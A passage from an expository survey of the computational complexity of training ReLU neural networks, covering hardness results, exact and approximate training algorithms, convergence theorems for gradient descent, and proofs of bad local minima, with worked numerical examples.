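Their construction uses functions that they call levees. A levee is a raised stripe across the plane of inputs, with height 1 along the middle and 0 outside. Four ReLUs produce one:

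ReLU(t + 2) − ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t − 1) + ReLU(t − 2), where t = x₂ − s·x₁.

The slope s sets the direction of the stripe and encodes a choice among several options. Data points near a vertical line force the network to form a levee, and a few points further away rule out every slope except the intended ones. For example, if the two options are the slopes 0 and 1, one of these points is (4, 2) with target 0. A levee of slope 0 has t = 2 there, and one of slope 1 has t = −2, so both output 0. A levee of slope ½ has t = 0 and outputs 1 instead of 0. Froese and Hertrich combine many such choices to encode a version of the satisfiability problem.

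### Exact weights and weights of limited length

For a network with one hidden layer and a single output, allowing exact real weights doesn't make the problem harder than NP. A hidden unit with output weight 3 computes the same thing as one with output weight 1 and all its incoming weights tripled, so we can assume that every output weight is 1 or −1. Once we also fix which examples activate which units, no unknown weights multiply each other. The squared error is then a convex quadratic function of the remaining weights under linear constraints, and it reaches its minimum at weights that are fractions of moderate length.

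This changes with a second output, because each hidden unit then has two output weights and rescaling can fix only one of them. The other still multiplies the unit's unknown incoming weights, so a perfect fit can require solving polynomial equations. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) proves that these equations can be as hard to solve as any polynomial equations. The class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, contains the problems that reduce in polynomial time to deciding whether a polynomial with integer coefficients has a real root. It contains NP and lies inside PSPACE, and most researchers believe that it differs from both. Training is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning that it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it, even with two inputs, two outputs, one hidden layer, a loss threshold of zero and only 13 different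 labels.

Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, had proved a similar theorem for networks with specially designed connections between units. They conjectured that it also held for fully connected networks. Bertschinger and colleagues confirmed this for ReLU networks and also showed that some datasets of whole numbers can be fitted perfectly only with irrational weights.

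Doron-Arad and Mossel nevertheless prove that training ReLU networks of any depth is NP-complete in the bit model. The two theorems are compatible because the first allows any real weights, while the second allows only fractions of polynomial length. If the loss threshold is zero and a dataset can be fitted perfectly only with the weight √2, the answer is "yes" with real weights and "no" with fractions. Both theorems are about running time on an ordinary digital computer, so the difference comes only from the permitted weights.

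Allowing some error can remove the difference in particular cases. No fraction satisfies x² = 2, but 1.414 makes the squared error (x² − 2)² less than one millionth. Bertschinger and colleagues thought that rounding might place approximate training in NP, but knew of no proof.

The table collects these results. All networks in it use ReLU, and "any" means that the number can grow with the problem.

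| Inputs | Hidden units | Outputs | Weights | Threshold | Complexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| any | a single ReLU | 1 | real | above zero | NP-hard |
| any | a single ReLU | 1 | real | zero | polynomial time |
| any | 2, one layer | 1 | real | zero | NP-hard |
| 2 | any, one layer | 1 | real | zero | NP-hard |
| 2 | any, one layer | 2 | real | zero | ∃ℝ-complete |
| any | any, any depth | any | short fractions | any | NP-complete |

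Because the problem is in NP, an algorithm can check proposed weights quickly, but the check doesn't identify which weights to try. With 100 subsets, the set-cover reduction allows 2^100 choices, or about 10^30, and trying them all at a billion checks per second would take about 40 trillion years. Faster algorithms exist for many instances, but a polynomial-time algorithm for every instance would prove P = NP.

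Whether the loss of given weights can be checked quickly also depends on the activation. For deep networks with polynomial activations such as t², Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that training in the bit model is #P-hard. They reduce from BitSLP, using an unusual loss that depends on one binary digit of the output. For the standard hinge loss, they prove a somewhat weaker result based on PosSLP.

### Exact algorithms and what they cost

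A single ReLU's loss is difficult to minimise because the weights determine which examples the unit is active on. In 2018, Raman Arora and colleagues published an algorithm that tries every activation pattern, meaning every way for the units to be active on some examples and inactive on the rest. The problem is convex and quick to solve once the pattern and the output signs are fixed, so the algorithm solves each case and keeps the best result.

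The one-weight network from the beginning has two patterns, one for positive weights and one for negative weights. Their lowest losses are 2 and 0.5, so comparing them gives the global minimum, 0.5, which gradient descent could miss.

With n examples there could be 2^n patterns for each unit. However, a unit switches between active and inactive along a line, plane or hyperplane, and with d inputs a hyperplane can split n points in only about n^d ways. For k hidden units and a convex loss, Froese and Hertrich give the running time as about

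2^k · n^(dk)

times a polynomial in the length of the input. This is polynomial if d and k are fixed, but the exponent quickly becomes too large. With two inputs, three hidden units and 1,000 examples, the formula already gives 8 × 10^18.

Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2023), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, found that a step in the published algorithm was incomplete. Arora and colleagues had claimed that the number of splits is at most twice the number of ways to choose d of the n points. For three points in three dimensions this bound is 2, but if the points don't lie on a line, a ReLU can be active on any of their 8 subsets. Brand and colleagues give a correct way to list all the splits in n^O(d) time.

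They also extend the method to several hidden layers and several outputs, if each hidden unit feeds only one later unit. The rescaling argument then works throughout the network. If the network has d inputs and q other units, the running time is n^O(d·q·2^q), again times a polynomial in the length of the input. The restriction is severe because every unit in an ordinary fully connected network feeds the whole next layer.

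Copying each unit once for every unit it feeds makes any network satisfy the condition. The new network can compute everything the old one could, so its lowest loss is no higher. But it is a different network, and it can be much larger. For three hidden layers of 10 units and a single output, copying gives 10 units in the last hidden layer, 100 in the middle one and 1,000 in the first, so the exponent in the running time contains a factor of at least 2^1,110. Brand and colleagues leave open whether exact training takes polynomial time for every fixed network in which hidden units feed more than one other unit.

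In 2020, Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen rewrote the training of a network with one hidden layer as a single convex program, which avoids trying combinations of activation patterns one by one. The program gives each possible pattern its own weight vectors, with linear constraints that keep each vector consistent with its pattern. For a fixed number of inputs, the number of patterns and the running time are both polynomial. As Froese and Hertrich point out, the method minimises a loss with an added penalty on the weights, and it may need as many hidden units as there are training examples. It doesn't contradict their theorem that training is NP-hard with two inputs, because that theorem concerns networks with fewer units.

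With enough units, fitting the data becomes easy. Boob, Dey and Lan (2018), in *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network*, give a polynomial-time algorithm that fits the data exactly if the first hidden layer is wide enough. One hidden layer with n units always suffices for n examples, as long as no two examples have the same input but different targets. A small case shows why. Suppose that the inputs are 1, 2 and 3 and the targets are 2, 0 and 5. Place the kinks at 0, 1 and 2:

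f(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1) + 7 ReLU(x − 2).

At x = 1 only the first unit is active, so its output weight must be 2. At x = 2 the first unit contributes 4, so the second must contribute −4. At x = 3 the first two contribute 6 − 8 = −2, so the third must contribute 7. Examples with several input features reduce to this case if we first project them onto a line where no two distinct inputs coincide.

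The set-cover dataset has nine distinct examples, so nine hidden units are enough to fit it exactly, however many subsets a cover needs. This doesn't solve set cover, because the threshold encodes the size of the cover only if the network is a single ReLU. The method uses one hidden unit per example and constructs the weights directly instead of finding them by gradient descent. Proofs that gradient descent also succeeds in wide networks need further conditions.

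Changing the loss can also make exact training easy. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier, 2021) shows that a single ReLU with any number of inputs can be trained in polynomial time if the loss is the largest error on any one example. Keeping every error within a given limit puts an upper bound on the weighted sum of each example's inputs and, if the target is larger than the limit, a lower bound too. These bounds are linear in the weights, so a linear program can find suitable weights. This loss is a poor choice when some of the data contain mistakes, because it depends only on the example with the largest error.

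### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

The NP-hardness results need no assumption, but lower bounds on specific running times need stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. Many of these bounds relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that 3-SAT with N variables takes at least 2^(cN) time for some constant c > 0. The algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic that refuted SETH in October 2026 refuted ETH too. According to Brunner and colleagues, they take

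2^O(N log log N / √(log N)) time.

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than N. For a million variables, the factor log log N / √(log N) is still about 0.97 with base-2 logarithms, ignoring constants. The new algorithms are therefore very far from polynomial time, and P versus NP remains open.

Assuming ETH, Froese and colleagues showed that trying activation patterns is close to the best possible method for one ReLU. They proved that no algorithm runs in F(d) · n^o(d) time for any computable function F, so the exponent of n must grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs d. The same bound holds under a different assumption because the reduction starts from a version of k-Clique in which each vertex has one of k colours and the clique must contain one vertex of each colour.

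The reduction uses two inputs per colour, so d = 2k. It places the vertices of each colour on a circle in that colour's two dimensions, with target 1. For each forbidden pair, meaning two vertices that cannot belong to the same clique, it adds many copies of their midpoint with target 0. If a ReLU outputs 1 at both ends of a segment, it also outputs 1 at the midpoint, so it cannot fit both vertices of a forbidden pair without a large loss. To fit k vertices without that loss, the vertices must form a clique. A training algorithm whose running-time exponent grows more slowly than d would therefore give a clique algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than k.

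*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) describes a hypothesis of Szeider's that rules out such clique algorithms. In its basic form, the hypothesis concerns graphs whose vertices lie in a k × k grid, where the clique must contain one vertex from each row. Trying all the choices takes 2^O(k log k) time. The k × k Clique Hypothesis states that no algorithm solves the problem in 2^o(k log k) time, and the new SAT algorithms are not known to refute it. Even without this hypothesis, the reduction shows that an algorithm for one ReLU that takes F(d) · n^c time, with a fixed exponent c, would give an algorithm with the same kind of running time for finding cliques of size k. Most researchers believe that no such clique algorithm exists.

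Other bounds hold in a slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It states that no algorithm can solve satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^c) time for any fixed c below 1. Brunner and colleagues show how to transfer such bounds through reductions. Manurangsi and Reichman's reduction for two ReLUs turns a 3-SAT formula with N variables and M clauses into 2N + M + 1 training examples. Because the number of examples is proportional to the formula's size, the Satisfiability Hypothesis implies that no algorithm can decide whether two ReLUs fit n examples exactly in 2^(n^c) time for any fixed c below 1. The corresponding bound under ETH rules out every 2^o(n) algorithm.

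Goel and colleagues proved two bounds for approximate training, where the average loss may exceed the minimum by up to δ and the weights and data are bounded in size. Their bound for two or more ReLUs on realisable data excludes 2^o(1/δ) time. It relies on Gap-ETH, the stronger hypothesis that it takes exponential time even to tell satisfiable formulas from those where every assignment violates a fixed share of the clauses. An algorithm that decides satisfiability can tell these two kinds of formula apart, so Gap-ETH is false as well. According to *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026), the new algorithms can even find the largest number of clauses that hold at once, if the number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables. Brunner and colleagues derive a slightly weaker gap result from the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Combined with Goel and colleagues' reduction,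 this result should exclude 2^((1/δ)^0.99) time.

Goel and colleagues ruled out 2^o(1/δ²) time for one ReLU on arbitrary data, assuming a hypothesis of their own. The hypothesis concerns graphs in which each vertex has at most a constant number of neighbours. It states that finding a fixed number of vertices with as many edges as possible between them takes exponential time, even if a rough approximation is enough. This hypothesis appears to fail along with ETH. A 3-SAT formula can express the exact problem with one variable per vertex, one per edge and a circuit that counts the chosen vertices and edges. The formula's size is proportional to the number of vertices, so the new algorithms solve the problem in less than exponential time.

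| Excluded running time | Original assumption | Status now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F(d) · n^o(d) for one ReLU with d inputs | ETH | same bound under the k × k Clique Hypothesis |
| 2^o(n) for fitting n examples exactly with two ReLUs | ETH | slightly weaker under the Satisfiability Hypothesis |
| 2^o(1/δ) for two or more ReLUs on realisable data | Gap-ETH | slightly weaker under the Satisfiability Hypothesis |
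| 2^o(1/δ²) for one ReLU on arbitrary data | hardness of dense subgraphs | support lost |

Goel and colleagues compared the last bound with a known 2^O(1/δ) method that learns to predict as well as the best ReLU but may output a different kind of function. They concluded that requiring the output to be a ReLU makes learning slower, though this is unproven without the hypothesis.

### Approximate solutions and typical data

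The set-cover dataset shows that reaching the exact minimum can matter very little. Choosing all three subsets gives a loss of 0.000003, compared with a minimum of 0.000002. Whenever a cover exists, choosing every subset gives one, so weights with a tiny loss are trivial to find, but reducing that loss to the minimum is hard.

Hardness of approximation therefore depends on how we measure the error. Training stays hard if we ask for a loss within a given factor of the minimum, because the minimum loss in the reduction is proportional to the size of the smallest set cover, which is hard to approximate within a logarithmic factor. Manurangsi and Reichman strengthen this result for one ReLU by reducing from a problem about logical circuits. With n inputs and m examples, they show that it is NP-hard to get within a factor of (nm)^(1/(log log nm)^c) for some constant c. This factor grows faster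 than any power of log(nm) but more slowly than any fixed power of nm. For two or more ReLUs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any factor unless P = NP, because the minimum can be zero, and a loss within any factor of zero must also be zero.

Small networks become tractable in theory if we instead accept an average loss within a fixed δ of the minimum. Goel and colleagues give a randomised algorithm for k ReLUs that takes 2^O(k⁵/δ²) time, times a polynomial in the number of inputs and examples. It samples about k⁴/δ² random examples, which represent the whole dataset well enough, and tries every activation pattern on them. On realisable data the exponent falls to about k³/δ, ignoring logarithmic factors. The weights, inputs and targets must be bounded, because otherwise scaling up the data could make any nonzero difference in loss larger than δ.

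For fixed k and δ this running time is polynomial, but Goel and colleagues call the algorithm impractical. With δ = 0.1, the term k⁵/δ² is 100 for one ReLU and 10 million for ten. Still, the theorem shows that getting reasonably close to the minimum need not be NP-hard just because finding it exactly is. Froese and Hertrich leave open how the number of inputs affects such approximation.

The reductions also do not show how often hard datasets occur. Goel and colleagues call their datasets "pathological" because they were built to encode combinatorial problems, and note that efficient algorithms may exist under further assumptions about the data. Researchers have found both algorithms and lower bounds for networks with one hidden layer on milder data, such as Gaussian inputs. The hard datasets also have more examples than hidden units, so the reductions do not apply to networks wide enough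 to fit every example.

Completeness for ∃ℝ is a mixed guide to how hard a problem is in practice. Bertschinger and colleagues write that it has historically been a strong predictor that even approximate solutions are hard to find. But they also note that specialised heuristics work well on the art gallery problem, an ∃ℝ-complete problem about placing guards so that they see a whole building. They add that gradient descent successfully trains neural networks with millions of units, though without any general guarantee.

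## What gradient descent is guaranteed to reach, and proofs that it can end badly

Finding the global minimum is NP-hard in the worst case, so general convergence theorems are about reaching a stationary point instead. For smooth losses, they bound the number of steps gradient descent needs to get close to one, but for ReLU losses they only describe where it ends up in the limit.

### A step count for smooth losses

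Call a loss smooth if, for some constant β, its gradient never changes by more than β times the distance moved:

‖∇L(u) − ∇L(w)‖ ≤ β ‖u − w‖ for all u and w.

This condition determines how far the loss must fall in one step. Let g be the gradient at w, and consider the loss at w − sg as s grows from 0 to the step size η.

1. At s = 0 the loss changes at the rate −‖g‖². By smoothness, the rate at s is at most −‖g‖² + βs‖g‖².
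2. Integrating from 0 to η gives L(w − ηg) ≤ L(w) − η‖g‖² + ½βη²‖g‖².
3. With η = 1/β, the loss therefore falls by at least ‖g‖²/(2β).
4. If the first T gradients are all longer than ε, the loss falls by more than Tε²/(2β) in total. It cannot fall by more than Δ, the difference between the starting loss and the lowest loss, so T < 2βΔ/ε².

Gradient descent must therefore reach a gradient of length at most ε within a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². Kornowski and Shamir (2021) state this bound in *Oracle Complexity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* without deriving it. The number of weights does not appear in the bound. With β = 10 and Δ = 1, reaching a gradient of length 0.01 takes at most 200,000 steps, and reaching one of length 0.001 takes at most 20 million. The guarantee is weaker with random batches, for which the standard bound is proportional to 1/ε⁴.

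A kink breaks the first step of this derivation. Take the one-weight network f(x) = ReLU(wx) again, now with the examples (1, −1) and (−1, −1). Its output is never negative, so it can't fit either target, and the loss is

L(w) = ½ (|w| + 1)² + ½.

The minimum is at w = 0, where the loss is 1. The slope jumps from −1 to 1 there over an arbitrarily short distance, so no constant β exists. With step size ½, gradient descent from w = 1/3 has gradient 4/3 and moves to −1/3, then back to 1/3 on the next step. This cycle repeats forever, with the loss at about 1.39 and the gradient's magnitude at 4/3. A run from w = 0.5 converges to the same cycle.

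Smaller steps make the cycle smaller. With step size η, the weight alternates between η/(2 − η) and its negative, so with η = 0.01 it stays about 0.005 from the minimum. The weight converges to the minimum only if the steps shrink during the run.

### Limit theorems for ReLU losses

Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions*, proved that shrinking steps are enough for a wide class of losses, including those of deep ReLU networks. Earlier theorems did not cover even (1 − ReLU(w))², the squared error of a single ReLU on one example, because they excluded downward kinks like the one at w = 0, where the slope falls from 0 to −2.

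In the theorem, each step uses a Clarke subgradient of the loss plus random noise that averages to zero. There are two main assumptions:

- The step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum. Steps of 1/k satisfy this. An infinite total lets the run travel as far as it needs to, and the finite sum of squares keeps the accumulated noise under control.
- The weights stay bounded throughout the run.

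Under these assumptions, with probability 1, every limit point of the run is Clarke stationary and the loss converges to some value.

The proof compares the run with a continuous path that always moves against some Clarke subgradient. As the steps shrink, the run follows such a path more closely. Along the path, the loss strictly decreases until it reaches a stationary point. If the run kept returning to a non-stationary point, the loss would fall by a fixed amount on each visit, which is impossible once the loss has settled. The decrease along the path is the difficult part to prove, because it fails for some pathological functions. It holds when the graph of the loss consists of finitely many smooth pieces that fit together regularly, as it does for every standard ReLU loss.

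Backpropagation does not always return a Clarke subgradient, however. Jérôme Bolte and Edouard Pauwels closed this gap in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning* (2019), using the conservative gradients that they had invented for the purpose. Their theorem covers stochastic gradient descent with random batches and whatever values backpropagation returns. It also allows slower shrinking, since the steps only have to vanish faster than 1/log k. Steps of 1/√k qualify here but not in the other theorem, because their squares are 1/k and have an infinite sum. (The steps themselves must still have an infinite sum, or the run could stall anywhere.)

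The conclusion is weaker, though, because the limit points are stationary only in the sense that zero belongs to the convex hull of the conservative gradient. This can hold even at points where the loss has a well-defined nonzero slope, as in the example ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at x = 0.

Neither theorem bounds the number of steps a run needs. The assumption of bounded weights is also restrictive, because some losses keep falling as the weights grow without limit. Davis and colleagues show that one can enforce this assumption by confining the weights to a bounded set or by adding a penalty that grows fast enough.

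### Why there is no general rate

A better proof could not supply the missing rate at this level of generality. For nonsmooth functions, no algorithm can guarantee a short gradient after any fixed number of steps, because the region where the gradient is short may be arbitrarily small, or even a single point, as for |t|. A more reasonable goal is to get within distance δ of a point that has a Clarke subgradient of length at most ε.

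Kornowski and Shamir proved that even this can take exponentially many steps. Their theorem covers every algorithm that learns about the function only by inspecting it near one chosen point after another, including algorithms that make random choices. For fixed constants c and C, any such algorithm, any number of steps T and any number of variables d ≥ 2, there is a function with these properties:

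- Its slopes never exceed C, its value at the origin is at most C above its lowest value, and it has a stationary point within distance C of the origin.
- With probability at least 1 − C·T·e^(−cd), all T points that the algorithm visits are at least c away from every point with a subgradient of length at most c.

To have a good chance of success, T must therefore grow exponentially with d. Trying every point on a grid also takes exponentially many steps, so no algorithm of this kind does fundamentally better.

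The hard function looks like a simple valley almost everywhere, with steep sides in all directions. At one hidden height along the valley, a narrow channel leads off sideways to a flat region that contains all the nearly stationary points. An algorithm gets no information about the channel's direction until it enters the channel. In high dimensions there are exponentially many directions to try, so a random guess almost certainly misses.

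The function is built from affine functions, projections, vector lengths and maxima, so the limit theorem of Davis and colleagues applies to it. With suitably shrinking steps and bounded weights, gradient descent approaches a stationary point, but it may take an astronomical number of steps. However, the hard function is not the training loss of a ReLU network, and a training program has access to the network and the data, which provide much more information than the values and slopes at the points it has visited. Whether the stationary points of training losses can be equally hard to find is a separate question.

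Replacing the function with a smooth approximation removes the kinks. Averaging the function's values over small random displacements gives such an approximation and takes little computation, but its smoothness constant β grows with the number of variables, and so does the bound 2βΔ/ε². Other approximations keep β independent of the number of variables, but Kornowski and Shamir show, under a mild assumption, that computing them takes exponentially many queries to the function.

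Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020 to relax the goal further by accepting any point where some average of the gradients within distance δ is short, and they gave algorithms that find such points within a guaranteed number of steps. In the cycle between 1/3 and −1/3, the two gradients are 4/3 and −4/3, so their average is zero, which fits the intuition that a minimum lies between the two points. Kornowski and Shamir object that in other cases a point can satisfy the definition without resembling a stationary point.

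### Finding the point where gradient descent stops

Even for smooth losses, the 1/ε² bound grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to write ε. Writing ε = 2^(−100) takes about a hundred bits, but the bound then allows around 2^200 steps. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) gives strong evidence that no algorithm can, in general, find the stopping point of gradient descent much faster than gradient descent does.

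Here, gradient descent runs on a smooth function over a bounded region with flat sides, such as a square. If a step leaves the region, the algorithm moves to the nearest point in the region. It stops when a step lowers the function by less than ε or, under another rule, when a step moves the point by less than ε. Finding a stopping point is equally hard under either rule. A stopping point always exists, because the function has a minimum somewhere in the region, and is easy to check. A problem whose solutions always exist and are easy to check cannot be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP, which most researchers doubt, so evidence of hardness has to come from smaller complexity classes.

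Two such classes fit gradient descent:

- PLS contains problems of local search. Given a huge set of candidates, a score for each and a rule that proposes a move from each, the task is to find a candidate that the proposed move does not improve. Gradient descent belongs here because each step lowers the function.
- PPAD contains problems that reduce to following paths in a huge graph, where each vertex has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Given the start of one path, the task is to find any other endpoint. Many problems about fixed points, which a map leaves where they are, belong to PPAD. A stopping point of gradient descent is a fixed point of its update rule.

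The problem therefore lies in both classes. Fearnley and colleagues proved that it is as hard as any other problem that lies in both, even for functions of two variables on the unit square. Given any PPAD problem and any PLS problem, a polynomial-time algorithm for it would solve at least one of the two, which nobody knows how to do. The proof also showed that PPAD ∩ PLS equals CLS, a class that Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou had defined in 2011 to describe continuous local search. They had conjectured that CLS was smaller.

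This is a stronger hardness result than the PSPACE theorem of Chatziafratis and colleagues, which concerned predicting the path gradient descent takes. The simplex method for linear programming can also carry out PSPACE computations, yet other algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time. Fearnley and colleagues rule out a similar polynomial-time alternative to gradient descent for smooth functions in general, unless every problem in PPAD ∩ PLS can be solved in polynomial time.

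The result does not transfer to ReLU training because it concerns arbitrary smooth functions built from arithmetic circuits, whereas a ReLU loss has kinks, a particular form and usually no bounds on its weights. It also depends on extreme precision. The 1/ε² bound implies that gradient descent finds a stopping point in polynomial time if 1/ε and the other parameters are only polynomially large.

### Bad local minima for almost any dataset

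Even a fast route to a stationary point may lead to a poor one. Consider three training examples, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), and a network with one hidden unit and an output bias:

f(x) = v · ReLU(wx + b) + c.

The weights v = 1, w = 1, b = −1 and c = 0 give ReLU(x − 1), which fits all three examples. But the same network has at least two kinds of bad local minimum.

| Hidden unit | Example of weights (v, w, b, c) | Network on the data | Loss |
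| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| inactive on all examples | (1, −1, −1, 1/3) | the constant 1/3 | 1/3 |
| active on all examples | (1, 1/2, 1, −7/6) | the line x/2 − 1/6 | 1/12 |
| active only at x = 2 | (1, 1, −1, 0) | ReLU(x − 1) | 0 |

In the first row, the unit is a dead ReLU. Its sums are −1, −2 and −3, so its slope is 0 on every example and backpropagation returns derivatives of 0 for w and b. The derivative for v is also 0 because the unit outputs 0. Gradient descent could still change only c, but c already has its best value, the mean of the targets. Small changes to the other weights leave the unit inactive, so they don't lower the loss.

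A dead unit in the first hidden layer stays dead under gradient descent because its inputs are the fixed training data, but a dead unit in a later layer can recover if training changes the earlier layers.

The second row shows that gradient descent can also get stuck under the opposite condition. The sums are 1, 1.5 and 2, and they stay positive after any small change, so near this point the network can only compute straight lines. The line with the smallest squared error is x/2 − 1/6, which the network already computes. To reduce the error further, training would have to move the kink in among the data, which raises the loss before lowering it.

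Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie turned this idea into a general theorem in another 2018 paper, *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*. It applies to squared error and networks with a single output and one hidden layer of at least two ReLUs. If the inputs are all distinct and no linear function (with an intercept) fits the data exactly, the training loss has infinitely many local minima, all above the global minimum, where the network does no better than linear regression. Few real datasets with more examples than input variables fit a linear function exactly, so the theorem covers almost all such datasets. Widening the network never removes these minima completely.

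The loss at such a minimum can be high, since linear regression does badly on many tasks. But the theorem only shows that these minima exist. A run has to start in the right region to end at one. In the simplest construction, this means each hidden unit must start on the same side of its kink for all the data, which is unlikely in a wide network with random starting weights.

### Spurious minima when a perfect fit exists

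One could object that these datasets are arbitrary, and that the loss might have no bad minima if a network of the same shape generated the targets. Researchers test this in a teacher-student model. A fixed teacher network with M hidden ReLUs produces the target for each input, and a student network with K hidden ReLUs is trained to match those targets. Each network's output is the sum of its hidden units' outputs. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the loss is the average over that whole distribution, as if the training set were infinite.

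In 2018 Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir gave a computer-assisted proof that bad local minima, often called spurious, exist even here. The proof covers students and teachers of equal width, from 6 to 20 units, where the teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, describe these minima using the dot products of the student's weight vectors with each other and with the teacher's. The conditions for a stationary point become a fixed set of equations in these products, however many inputs there are. At a spurious minimum, some of the student's units point away from the teacher vectors they should match, and the other units compensate.

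A simple identity shows why compensation is possible. If a student unit has the weights −v instead of v, its output is

ReLU(−v·x) = ReLU(v·x) − v·x,

so the error is the linear function −v·x. The correctly aligned units can cancel part of a linear error by turning and changing length, which introduces smaller errors of their own. At some point the two effects balance and the gradient is zero. The reversed unit then has no downhill route back to the correct direction.

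The number of reversed units determines the loss, so runs end at a few separate loss levels. With 17 units in both networks, most of the simulated runs got trapped at one of these levels. Huang and colleagues find the levels by assuming that there are two groups of units, reversed and aligned, and that all units within each group play the same role. The simulations agree well with the result, but the assumption does not rule out minima of other shapes.

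Giving the student one extra unit removes some of the spurious minima. Safran and co-authors proved in 2021 that slightly widening the student can turn its old spurious minima into saddle points, from which the loss can decrease further. Huang and colleagues calculated that the family with one reversed unit disappears, while families with two or more survive in a changed form that uses the extra unit. Adding a unit with zero weights to an old minimum does not produce these surviving minima, so studying the curvature at the old minima did not reveal them.

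In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified every stationary point in the smallest case, which has two student units and two teacher vectors of length 1, at most 90 degrees apart. If neither student weight vector is zero, each stationary point is a global minimum or a saddle, so none is a bad local minimum. They also proved that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point.

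The route still passes close to a bad stationary point when the starting weights are small. Both student units first turn towards the direction halfway between the teacher vectors, because that direction gives the strongest signal. For teacher vectors at right angles, this lowers the loss from about 0.66 to about 0.089, where the units are nearly identical and the gradient almost vanishes. The small difference between the units then grows exponentially, and each moves to its own teacher vector. Li and colleagues show that, under certain conditions on the starting weights, the time before the units separate grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. A program that stops as soon as the gradient is small could stop on this plateau, before the units separate.

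### A theorem that training misses the global minimum

The results so far show that bad endings exist, and simulations show that runs can reach them. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2025), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, prove something about probabilities. They consider a sequence of larger and larger ReLU networks, trained with squared error from random starting weights. Write wₙ for the weights after n steps. Their theorem states that

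P( infₙ L(wₙ) > inf_w L(w) ) → 1

as the networks grow. The left side of the inequality is the best loss that the run ever approaches, even if it continues forever, and the right side is the lowest loss that any weights can approach. So with probability tending to 1, a gap remains between them. The theorem uses these infima because a deep network might have no global minimum at all, only weights that come ever closer to the lowest possible loss.

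The assumptions are as follows:

- The number of inputs is fixed, all inputs lie in a fixed box, and no two examples have the same input.
- The total number of weights tends to infinity, through width, depth or both. Some fixed function of the first hidden layer's width, which may grow as fast as one likes, bounds the width of every other layer.
- The starting weights and biases are independent and, in the simplest version, normally distributed around zero.
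- The probability that the lowest possible training loss is above zero tends to 1.

There is no condition on the step sizes, which may even be negative, or on the batch sizes. The theorem covers plain stochastic gradient descent and eight refinements of it, among them Adam, a widely used method that adapts the step size of each weight to its past gradients. All nine methods leave a weight unchanged if its gradient has been zero at every step so far. The popular variant AdamW does not, because it also shrinks every weight a little at each step, and the theorem doesn't cover it. (Shrinking alone would not revive a dead unit, though. If all its weights and its bias shrink by the same factor, a negative sum stays negative.)

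For wide networks the proof has two parts. The first is that a wide first layer almost certainly contains at least three units that are dead from the start, which none of the nine methods can reactivate. For example, if the network has one input between 0 and 1, a unit whose weight w and bias b are both standard normal is dead when b and w + b are both negative, which has probability 3/8. With 20 such units, the chance that fewer than three are dead is already below 1%.

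The second part shows that three dead units are a waste. Three ReLUs can form a narrow spike,

(ReLU(t + δ) − 2 ReLU(t) + ReLU(t − δ)) / δ,

which equals 1 at t = 0 and vanishes once t is more than δ away. If the lowest loss is above zero, the network makes an error on some example. With three spare units, it could place a spike on that example and reduce the error without changing any other output. The best loss with three dead units is therefore strictly higher than the best loss overall.

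The gap this argument leaves between the loss training reaches and the lowest possible loss can be very small. For example, correcting an error of 0.1 on one of 10,000 examples lowers the average squared error by one millionth. Do and colleagues stress that training may still reach a loss close to the lowest one. In the cases their theorem covers, though, convergence to global minima cannot explain the success of training.

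The result also covers fewer cases than it appears to. A network with one hidden layer and as many hidden units as examples can fit distinct inputs exactly, so for such networks the fourth assumption requires more examples than hidden units, however wide the network becomes. This excludes the overparameterised networks for which other theorems prove convergence to zero loss. Even the general version, which allows other distributions, needs random first-layer biases that are not vanishingly small compared with the weights, so it does not cover the common choice of starting all biases at zero.

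Finally, the theorem holds the number of inputs fixed as the width grows, and the necessary width can be enormous. In the proof, a unit is dead only if it is inactive on the entire box. For a small greyscale image with 784 pixels scaled between 0 and 1, the positive weights of a typical unit add up to about 313 if the weights are standard normal. The unit would then need a bias below −313 to be inactive everywhere. No network of realistic width would contain three such units by chance.

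Very deep networks can fail in a worse way. Suppose all the weights and biases into one of the later layers start negative. The inputs to that layer come from ReLUs and are never negative, so the whole layer is inactive on every example. The layers above it then receive the same values for every input, and the network can only output a constant. No gradient passes back through the inactive layer, so training never reactivates it, and the best constant the network can learn is the mean of the targets. The final loss can be high, as it was for the dead unit in the example with three data points.

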